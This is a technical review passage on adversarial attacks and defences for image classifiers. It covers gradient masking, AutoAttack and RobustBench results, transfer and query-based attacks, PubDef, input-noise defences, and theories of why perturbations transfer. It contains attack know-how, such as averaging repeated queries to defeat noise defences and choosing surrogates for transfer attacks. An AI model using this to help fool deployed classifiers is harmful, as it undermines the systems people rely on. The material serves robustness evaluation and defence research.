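Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had 95.1% accuracy under direct FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 53.7% on FGSM images made on an ordinary network, and to 0.0% under direct PGD.

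A gap in the other direction doesn't rule out masking, because the black-box attack may have missed the same images. A small gap can also have other causes, as the 4.1% cell suggests. The testing framework *Auto-ART* screens models with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between white-box and black-box results. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, this threshold would catch the FGSM-trained network under a single-step test but miss some subtler cases below.

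### AutoAttack and Square Attack

AutoAttack combines three gradient attacks with one that needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, in a non-targeted version;
- a targeted version of Auto-PGD, with a loss based on ratios between logit differences;
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
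- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores.

The ratio loss helps with overconfident models, because multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it. Square Attack is included for models whose misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the measured robust accuracy is no higher than it would be under the strongest attack alone.

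In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate part of the process on 50 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained model. The model labelled 46 images correctly before the attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 19 of them, leaving 27. Auto-PGD with the ratio loss succeeded on one of those 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 26 out of 50, or 52%.

If a model's gradients are informative, Square Attack should find few adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports such a result for CIFAR-10. It studies fast adversarial training, which takes less compute than training against many-step attacks but sometimes collapses and leaves a model with no real robustness. With the paper's safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and the ResNet-18 models averaged 50.45% accuracy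 under AutoAttack. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had missed, and the paper describes this as consistent with the absence of gradient masking.

Square Attack alone would be a poor test, though, because a defence can hinder an attacker who relies on scores while doing almost nothing against one who has the gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tests a face classifier with MID, a defence meant to protect the privacy of training data. This classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD. An undefended classifier of the same design kept 0.2% under Square Attack.

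### What RobustBench lists, and four results that fell

RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It runs all of AutoAttack on each model and replaces the result if someone finds a stronger attack. Four such replacements show that gradient masking can inflate a model's measured accuracy even when the attacks include Square Attack.

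| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the accuracy | The same model without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 | Transfer from the model it builds on | 66.56 |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 72.08 | 68.94 | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients | 71.07 |
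| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | Auto-PGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack | not listed |

The first three defences add a component to a model that already had adversarial training. The neural ODE block treats part of the network as a process that evolves over time, and MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Each addition appeared to improve robustness by one to five percentage points under AutoAttack, but each modified model did slightly worse than the original under the best known attack.

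The neural ODE result is especially relevant to black-box attacks because the attacker made images on the earlier model and transferred them to the modified one, lowering its accuracy by seven points. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the same defended model kept 88.1% accuracy on images from an ordinary surrogate, even at a budget of 25.5/255, and was the most accurate of the four defended models tested. The attack from an ordinary surrogate therefore did not reveal a weakness that an attack from a closely related defended model revealed at less than a third of the budget.

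For MeanSparse, the attacker replaced the component with a smoother one to calculate gradients, then tested the resulting images on the real model. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the model's outputs can jump after a small change to the image. According to RobustBench, another evaluation reduced the accuracy of a different model with this defence to 0.16%.

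Croce and colleagues accept only defences on their leaderboard that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation while classifying. They argue that other defences, unless they come with a provable guarantee, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. These rules exclude many defences designed to confuse black-box attackers.

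The highest robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, from a model that labels 93.68% of clean images correctly. That robust accuracy still appears to be the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 in late 2026. Bunzel reports 75.28% under AutoAttack for the first MeanSparse model in the table, but that model's best known figure is now 73.10%. The top model used 300 million synthetic images in training, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. A network from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper scores 44.04% on the list.

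### Queries against adversarial training

Adversarial training also makes attacks that query the model less successful. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave Square Attack 1,000 queries per image. The attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.2%, but an adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 85.3% to 67.3%. It therefore succeeded on about 21% of the images that the defended model had first classified correctly, compared with almost 100% for the undefended model.

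RobustBench lists what appears to be the same defended model at 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a success rate of 32%. With a thousand queries, the attacker therefore achieved about two thirds of the white-box success rate. With 100 queries, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 77.9%, a success rate of about 9%.

Transfer attacks could lower this model's accuracy about as much as an attack using 1,000 queries. Sitawarin and colleagues made images with 11 gradient attacks on each of 24 public models, half of which were trained for some kind of robustness. The most effective of these 264 combinations reduced the attacked model's accuracy to 68.8%. Finding it required trying all of them on that model, which an attacker with one submission per image couldn't do.

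Defended models also resist label-only attacks. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump needed an average change of 0.028 per colour value (about 7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale) to fool the undefended model and 0.154 (about 39 steps) to fool the adversarially trained one. These averages don't give a success rate at 8/255.

### Training against public surrogates

Adversarial training costs clean accuracy, 11 percentage points in this comparison. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for a developer who won't accept that loss and worries mainly about attackers using public models. It trains a network on clean images and on adversarial images made on other people's models:

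$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x^*_S, y) \,\big]$$

Here $x^*_S$ is an image that the developer makes by running PGD on a public surrogate $S$, picked at random from a small set at each training step. PubDef's surrogates don't change during training, so the developer can make all the images before it starts, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, where the attack changes as the defended network learns.

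The researchers first considered training a separate model against each of four surrogates and choosing one of these models at random for each image. Even with the best selection probabilities, the expected accuracy was 73.0% against an attacker who also chose optimally. A single network trained against all four surrogates was 90.4% to 96.3% accurate, depending on the surrogate.

For CIFAR-10, the four surrogates used to train PubDef were an ordinary network, one trained to resist l-infinity attacks, one trained to resist l2 attacks, and one trained to handle corrupted images. PubDef kept 96.1% accuracy on clean images and 88.6% under the most effective of the 264 transfer attacks, though it was trained against only four of these attacks. Attacks that used several surrogates at once were no more effective, leaving accuracy at 91.7% or higher.

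Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of surrogates. Leaving out the ordinary network lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.4%, while leaving out the one trained on corrupted images lowered it to 56.9%. Accuracy averaged 77.3% when the researchers drew one random model from each of the four groups. When they drew models at random without regard to group, it averaged 62.9%, below the adversarially trained model's 68.8%.

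The main objection to PubDef is that it protects against only one way of making adversarial images, and images made in other ways can still fool it within the same perturbation budget. Direct PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Square Attack, which doesn't need a surrogate, reduced it to 55.2% with 100 queries and 8.8% with 1,000. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and intend PubDef for services that keep their weights secret and have other protection against repeated queries.

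They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a private surrogate. None of the 24 public models is another PubDef network, but anyone with the training images and the published method could train one. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that attacks from such a network would be a much harder test, since the only wide surrogate that worked well against their defended network was a separately trained copy of it.

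Other defences against transfer train several networks to have different weaknesses, so an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, kept 33.4% and 30.1% accuracy under the most effective transfer attack. Adding adversarial training raised their accuracy to 59.6% and 66.7%, still slightly below that of the single adversarially trained network.

### Random noise in the input

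A developer can also make the answers to queries less reliable. Qin et al. proposed adding fresh random noise to every image before the model classifies it. Most score-based attacks compare the scores of two similar images, and the noise can hide a small difference between those scores.

Suppose a change to a cat image lowers the true margin by 0.1, but noise makes each measured margin vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the measured margin falls only 56% of the time. Square Attack would keep many unhelpful changes and undo many helpful ones.

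Sitawarin and colleagues tested this defence on three CIFAR-10 models, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The larger value is about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Model | Noise | No attack | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Undefended | 0.01 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 53.2 |
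| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | None | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6 | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

The larger amount of noise raised the undefended model's accuracy against 1,000-query attacks from 0.2% to 66.2%, almost as high as the adversarially trained model's accuracy without noise. It also lowered clean accuracy by seven points. PubDef with the same noise had the highest accuracy against 1,000-query attacks, but it lost most of its advantage on clean images.

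These results probably overstate the protection, because the standard Square Attack queries each candidate image only once. An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and average the scores. In the example above, averaging 100 measurements of each image would show the correct direction 92% of the time, but would use 200 queries instead of two. Noise therefore means each comparison needs more queries, but it doesn't remove any adversarial images. White-box attackers can similarly average the gradient over several random draws. Wang and colleagues used five draws per step against defences with random components.

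### Altered scores and secret defences

A service can also defend its model by altering the scores it returns and leaving the image unchanged. For example, it can round the probabilities, which greatly weakened Bhagoji and colleagues' attack. At the extreme, it can return no scores at all.

Label-only attacks can get around defenses that alter a model's scores, because they don't use the scores and the decision boundary stays where it was. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which is why HopSkipJump had to make much larger changes to fool the adversarially trained model.

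Services can also limit the number of queries and monitor them for patterns that suggest an attack.

Some developers instead keep the details of a defence secret. Wang and colleagues tested whether this secrecy helps purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes before an image reaches the classifier. They put eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ImageNet classifier, including a simple blur, JPEG compression and several diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then remove it. The attacker made images using a ninth purifier and never queried the other eight. At a budget of 4/255, these images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. This is evidence that hiding the purifier gives little protection when the attacker has full access to the classifier behind it, as in this test. It doesn't show how well the images would work if the classifier were secret too.

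## Why images transfer and why queries are costly

Transfer attacks and query attacks both need a direction in which to change the image. How well a direction works depends largely on its angle to the attacked model's gradient, and that angle explains much of the earlier results.

### Following another model's gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacked model's loss at image $x$, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's gradient at the same image. A transfer attacker with an l2 budget of $\epsilon$ moves the image that far along $\hat g$. Over a short step, the attacked model's loss rises by the dot product of the step and the gradient:

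$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \delta \cdot g = \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos(\hat g, g), \qquad \delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula. A white-box attacker would move along $g$ itself, where the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box loss increase that a transfer attacker gets. For example, if $g$ is (3, 4) and $\hat g$ points along (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6. A step of length 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the white-box attacker.

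Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The share of the white-box increase the attacker gets depends on how often the two models' signs agree. If they agree on values that carry 60% of the total slope and disagree on the other 40%, the attacker gets 20% of the white-box increase.

Transfer rates depend on which model is the surrogate, although the cosine is the same either way. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary surrogate fooled their defended network on 1.5% of images, while images made on a defended network fooled an ordinary one about 16% of the time. The other factor in the formula, $\|g\|_2$, depends only on the attacked model. If adversarial training shrinks that gradient, an attack with the same cosine does less damage to a defended model than to an ordinary one.

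The approximation fails when the loss function is curved. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, which grows with the square of the step length $\epsilon$. Changing every CIFAR-10 colour value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74, where this bound is 12 times as large as at the common l2 limit of 0.5. The approximation is also unreliable when an overconfident model has a gradient close to zero at the original image, and it predicts the loss rather than the label.

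A cosine can't exceed 1, so under this account a transfer attack never beats a direct one. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network kept 4.1% accuracy under direct PGD but 0% under transfer, so the approximation must have failed there. Demontis and colleagues also saw transfer beat direct attacks when the attacks corrupted a model's training data, and they suggest that a smoother surrogate can help the attacker avoid poor local optima.

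### What a direction costs in queries

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/3,072, so the cosine is typically about 0.018 in size, and it is negative as often as positive.

Suppose an attacker instead measures the slope exactly along $k$ random directions, all at right angles to each other. The measurements reveal the part of the gradient that lies in the space those directions span, which on average contains $k/d$ of its squared length, where $d$ is the number of colour values. Moving along that part gives

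$$\cos \approx \sqrt{k/d}$$

For 100 measurements on CIFAR-10 this is $\sqrt{100/3072}$, or 0.18. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.18 is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 100 measurements, which would take 200 queries at two per slope. The attacker can compute a new surrogate gradient after every step without querying the target. This is why surrogates save so many queries in attacks such as EigenBA and P-RGF.

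| Cosine with the true gradient | Measurements on CIFAR-10 | Measurements on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 1,500 |
| 0.18 | 100 | 4,900 |
| 0.50 | 770 | 37,600 |
| 0.90 | 2,490 | 121,900 |

Doubling the cosine takes four times as many measurements. The ImageNet column assumes the standard 150,528 input values, and it suggests that a surrogate with a given cosine should help far more there than on CIFAR-10. In practice, EigenBA's surrogate saved a smaller share of queries on ImageNet. However, the attacks it was compared with don't search at random, and a surrogate may match the attacked model less closely on ImageNet.

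Information from the two sources also adds together. An attacker who starts with a surrogate cosine of 0.18 and measures 100 further directions reaches a cosine of about 0.25, almost exactly what 200 measurements would give without a surrogate.

Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a median of 67 queries. It can succeed with so few, despite the numbers above, because a direction only weakly aligned with the gradient is often good enough. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average l2 distance of only 0.180 on their CIFAR-10 network, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker go almost ten times as far. If the loss were linear, the attacker would need a cosine of only about 0.10, which takes 33 measurements to reach. This is only an order-of-magnitude check, since the networks differ and Square Attack doesn't measure slopes. But the same arithmetic may explain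 why defended models take more queries. If the shortest successful perturbation is three times as long, the attacker needs three times the cosine and therefore nine times the measurements.

Labels carry less information than scores, but the difference is smaller than one might expect when estimating a single gradient direction. At the decision boundary, each label gives the sign of the slope along one tested direction. If the boundary were flat, HopSkipJump would need about 160 labels for its estimate to reach a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the true gradient. The full attack needs many more labels because it makes a new estimate in every round.

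### Simple surrogates and stable losses

Demontis and colleagues tested the gradient account on handwritten digits (eights against nines) and on Android malware, but not on CIFAR-10. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the attacked model on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated everything ten times. They used several kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and small neural networks, and tested a complex version and a simpler, more strongly regularised version of each.

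When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and attacks transferred between them came closer to the white-box result. Both correlations were statistically significant. Within each kind of classifier, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack directly. It was also the better surrogate on average, even when trained on a fifth of the surrogate data. Gradient size wasn't useful for comparing the vulnerability of different kinds of classifier, because the model with the largest gradients wasn't the most vulnerable.

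A third quantity, the variance of the loss when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of data, explains why some surrogates work better. A complex model has bumps in its loss that depend on the particular training set. An attack that climbs one of these bumps produces an image with a high loss only on that model.

This fits the gains that Li, Guo and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 by averaging over random changes to a surrogate's weights, which smooths out such bumps. But the most regularised surrogate isn't always best, because stability helps only if the gradient also points in a useful direction. Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained surrogates did far worse than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, though they did better on ImageNet.

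Demontis and colleagues also recommend using the whole perturbation budget rather than stopping at the first wrong label, because the attacked model may still correctly classify an image that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary.

### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021), the paper behind one of the ensemble defences that PubDef's developers tested, turns gradient similarity into formal limits on the transfer rate. Let $F$ be the surrogate and $G$ the attacked model. For a targeted attack with an l2 budget, the lower bound is

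$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients on any image and label. The terms $c_F$ and $c_G$ measure the change in each model's loss relative to the size of its gradient. The theorem assumes that both models' gradients change at a rate of at most $\beta$.

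The bound rises with gradient similarity, as expected, but it is too loose to predict a transfer rate. The paper defines $c_F$ as a maximum over all images and $c_G$ as a minimum. For two identical models, $c_F$ can't be below $c_G$, so the bound is at most zero whenever its denominator is positive, even though every successful image transfers.

The upper bound is

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

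where $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the target class on any original image, $B$ limits the size of the gradients, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest cosine. It holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. A single original image that either model already considers close to the target class breaks that condition.

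The formula shows why low gradient similarity isn't enough to prevent transfer. With invented values of $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\epsilon B = 1$, $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$ and a combined clean loss of 0.2, reducing the highest cosine from 1 to 0 lowers the bound only from 8.0% to 7.2%. Doubling $\beta$ then raises it to 8.7%. Two curved losses can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and similar gradients nearby.

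In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers trained ensembles with a penalty on gradient similarity. The full TRS method also penalizes the largest gradient near each image, to make the models smoother. The table gives accuracy under direct attack, in percent.

| Ensemble | FGSM, budget 0.02 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity penalty only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similarity penalty and smoothness at the original image | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
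| Full TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |

The ensemble trained with only the similarity penalty resists a single-step attack but fails completely against PGD's repeated steps at half the budget. Full TRS does much better against PGD. These attacks target whole ensembles, so they test the theory only indirectly. The budget of 0.02 is also about 5/255, well below the usual one.

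The paper also reports a transfer attack that used ordinary ensembles as surrogates, with 18 attempts per image. At a perturbation budget of 0.06, about 15/255, TRS kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble fell below 6%.

### Networks that learn from adversarial images

None of this explains why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the similarity to the training data. (Andrew Ilyas also led the work on query-limited attacks described earlier.) They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $\phi$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

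$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features. If two networks learn the same ones, a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

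The main experiment tests this on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a class $t$.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it $t$.
3. Change its label in the training set to $t$, although a person still sees a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of normal test images correctly when $t$ was drawn at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. It scored 43.7% when $t$ followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". The lower score is more impressive because a network that had learned from the visible content would label every cat a deer and score close to zero. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real deer.

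To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images relabelled using a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images. Shared features would produce this pattern, but five architectures are few, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

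### Objections to non-robust features

The perturbations may also add a little visible content from the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the random version and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. It explains the fixed-rule result less easily, because the visible content there points to the wrong class.

A more serious objection is that some adversarial images don't use such features at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed images that fool one network but don't transfer, and found that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and argue that it supports their account of transfer, because the images that fail to transfer are also the ones that contain nothing useful to learn.

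Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these images "adversarial bugs" and tried to count them. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of four copies trained from different random starts. A sizeable share of the successful images barely affected the copies at small budgets, but most affected them at larger budgets, so PGD seems to favour shared features when the budget is large enough to alter them.

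Bugs also usually stop working when the image changes slightly. At 16/255, ordinary targeted PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time after small random crops, rotations and colour changes. Images designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their original label. This may be why input diversity helps a transfer attacker, since a perturbation that must work under random resizing can't depend on a bug.

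Crawford and colleagues use agreement between copies to decide what counts as a feature, so their counts can't independently prove that features cause transfer. Their tests with random crops and with retraining are better evidence. Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate changes to its weights, protects it specifically against bugs. Li, Guo and colleagues' surrogate retraining has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation, and may improve transfer by leaving the attacker fewer bugs to find.

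Another part of the original argument now has weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and found that standard training on it produced a somewhat robust network. When Crawford and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the network kept 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the training set still contains non-robust features.

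Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and its title indicates that they fail this test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Either view could be true without affecting transfer much, because a shortcut that many networks learn is as useful to an attacker as a real property of cats.

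### Why defended and ordinary models share few images

If adversarial training discourages non-robust features, an adversarially trained model should respond to different patterns from an ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues looked for this difference in spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are gradual changes across the image and high frequencies are fine detail. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three ImageNet architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B), taking the Fourier transform of each model's input gradient to see which frequencies affected the model most.

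The ordinary models were about equally sensitive to most of the spectrum but did not respond to some parts, including the very lowest frequencies. The defended models responded mainly to those parts. Transfer was generally strong between models with the same kind of training and very weak between the two kinds.

This fits the gradient formula, because a Fourier transform preserves the cosine between two gradients. If two models respond to entirely separate frequencies, the cosine is zero. If a defended model's gradient lies entirely in frequencies that hold 4% of an ordinary model's squared gradient, the cosine is at most $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 0.2.

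Similar frequency maps don't guarantee transfer, however. The maps show how strongly a model responds to each frequency, but not where the light and dark bands fall, so two models can have identical maps and perpendicular gradients. The evidence therefore explains why transfer fails between ordinary and defended models better than why it succeeds within each group. It also comes from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images have a much narrower range of frequencies.

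In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared which parts of an image each classifier is sensitive to. The similarity was consistently positive between defended ImageNet classifiers, but close to zero between two ordinary classifiers and between a defended and an ordinary one. They argue that adversarial training pushes different architectures towards the same remaining weaknesses, which would explain why plain PGD transferred between their defended models as well as OPS did.

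The frequency account also doesn't explain why defended models are sometimes better surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that perturbations from the adversarially trained models transferred better. Together with Jiang and Chen's opposite results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this suggests that the outcome depends on the dataset and the models rather than on a fixed split of the frequency spectrum.

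### Crowded representations

Recent theoretical work tries to explain models' shared weaknesses by how networks represent features internally. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents features as directions in a layer's outputs. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and the features interfere.

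Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "cat" as (1, 0), "truck" as (0, 1) and "frog" as (−0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of frog evidence also raises the truck score by 0.8 and lowers the cat score by 0.6. An attacker can therefore turn a cat towards "truck" partly by adding a little frog evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the same mechanism to explain why perturbations look like noise: they alter many otherwise unrelated features that overlap in the network.

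In a small linear network, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best perturbation exactly. It is proportional to $W^\top(w_t - w_y)$, where $W$ maps the input to the crowded layer, and $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the directions of the target and true classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this calculated perturbation for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the training data influence that arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar weaknesses.

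It is less certain that this explanation applies to real CIFAR-10 classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other image sets, mostly with a narrow layer inserted before the output, and report that attacks on them have the predicted structure. But an ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions just before its output and only ten classes, so the class directions need not overlap. The researchers respond that regularised training can compress a network in the same way without an inserted layer, and they present superposition as sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

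Two models don't need similar internal representations for attacks to transfer, either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. If the first computes $Vh(x)$, the second could compute $(VA^{-1})(Ah(x))$ for any invertible matrix $A$. A perturbation added to the image has exactly the same effect on both outputs. A perturbation $\delta$ added to the internal representation changes the first network's output by $V\delta$ and the second's by $VA^{-1}\delta$, so it typically doesn't transfer. The paper's tests on image classifiers found the same contrast. All the CIFAR-10 attacks described here change the image, so their transfer depends on whether the two models respond alike to changes in its pixels.

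## What benchmarks and surveys add

Most of the numbers so far come from papers that test their own attack or defence, each with its own model, budget and query cap. A benchmark instead reruns many attacks on the same models under the same rules. A survey usually copies published numbers into one table, which can hide large differences between the original experiments.

### 48% beside 100%

In their 2019 survey, Bhambri and colleagues list ZOO with a 100% success rate for non-targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and an attack by Moon et al. with a success rate "as low as 48%". The second result is more impressive because Moon, An and Song (2019) attacked an adversarially trained network in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*.

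| | ZOO | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 48% |
| Attacked network | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
| Limit on the change | None | 8/255 |
| Queries per image | About 510,000 (later estimate) | 1,261 on average |

Moon and colleagues report that their success rate on this network was comparable to that of white-box PGD. Mądry and colleagues' direct attack on a similar network succeeded on 47.5% of the images it first classified correctly, so 48% was about as much as a black-box attack could be expected to achieve. The survey's table lists the network only as "ResNet-32" and gives no query count for ZOO, so readers have to check the original papers to see the problem.

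The attack itself is an ancestor of Square Attack and RayS. Moon and colleagues noticed that PGD's perturbations mostly end with every colour value at one edge of the budget or the other, so they search only among those. The attacker has to choose which values to raise by $\epsilon$, and lowers all the others by $\epsilon$. If $S$ is the set of raised values and $F(S)$ the resulting loss, the gain from adding a value $e$ is

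$$\Delta(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S)$$

The attack starts with blocks of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 192 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, counting each colour separately. The attacker measures the gain from raising each block, raises the best one, and would then normally have to measure the other 191 again. To save queries, the attacker assumes that gains only shrink as more blocks are raised. Suppose the next-best blocks had gains of 0.7 and 0.4. If the first now measures 0.5, it still beats 0.4, so the attacker can raise it without measuring the others again. The attacker later lowers blocks again where that helps, then splits every block into four and repeats the process.

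The assumption of shrinking gains isn't always true. In the paper's counterexample, which has two inputs, raising the first adds 0.57 to the loss and raising the second adds another 1.43. But the assumption seems to be close enough to true in practice. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a version of this search without the shortcuts reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD did on the same defended network.

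### Other copying errors

Two more rows in the survey's non-targeted CIFAR-10 table look like ImageNet results. The l2 distances for Boundary Attack and Opt-Attack, 4.8758 and 4.9339, match the survey's ImageNet figures to three decimal places. Opt-Attack's query count is identical in both tables, and Boundary Attack's is exactly double. The distances are also implausibly large for CIFAR-10. The survey gives Boundary Attack a distance of only 0.2395 for targeted attacks, and non-targeted attacks, which are easier, shouldn't need a change 20 times as large.

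The ImageNet tables have a similar problem. Bhambri and colleagues describe Bandits as a non-targeted attack in their text but list it among the targeted attacks, with 1,117 queries on Inception-v3. The attack by Moon and colleagues is listed there with 7,485, so Bandits looks almost seven times as efficient. In the survey's non-targeted table, Moon and colleagues' attack needs 722 queries on Inception-v3, fewer than Bandits.

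Surveys can also mislabel units. The survey lists l2 distances of 3.6864, 0.00101 and 0.00115 for three settings of AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, on CIFAR-10. The last two, like the limit listed earlier for QEBA, are too small to be l2 distances between stored images. If they are mean squared errors, 0.00101 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 1.8.

### BlackboxBench

A benchmark avoids these errors by rerunning the attacks. Zheng and colleagues released BlackboxBench in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It includes 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks, all published between 2017 and 2023, so it omits newer methods such as RIBA and DPAttack. The benchmark tests each attack with and without a target class, and under both l2 and l-infinity limits where the method allows it.

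They count 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack against one model in one setting. Transfer attacks make up 13,332 of these, since a tester can try the same altered images on many models.

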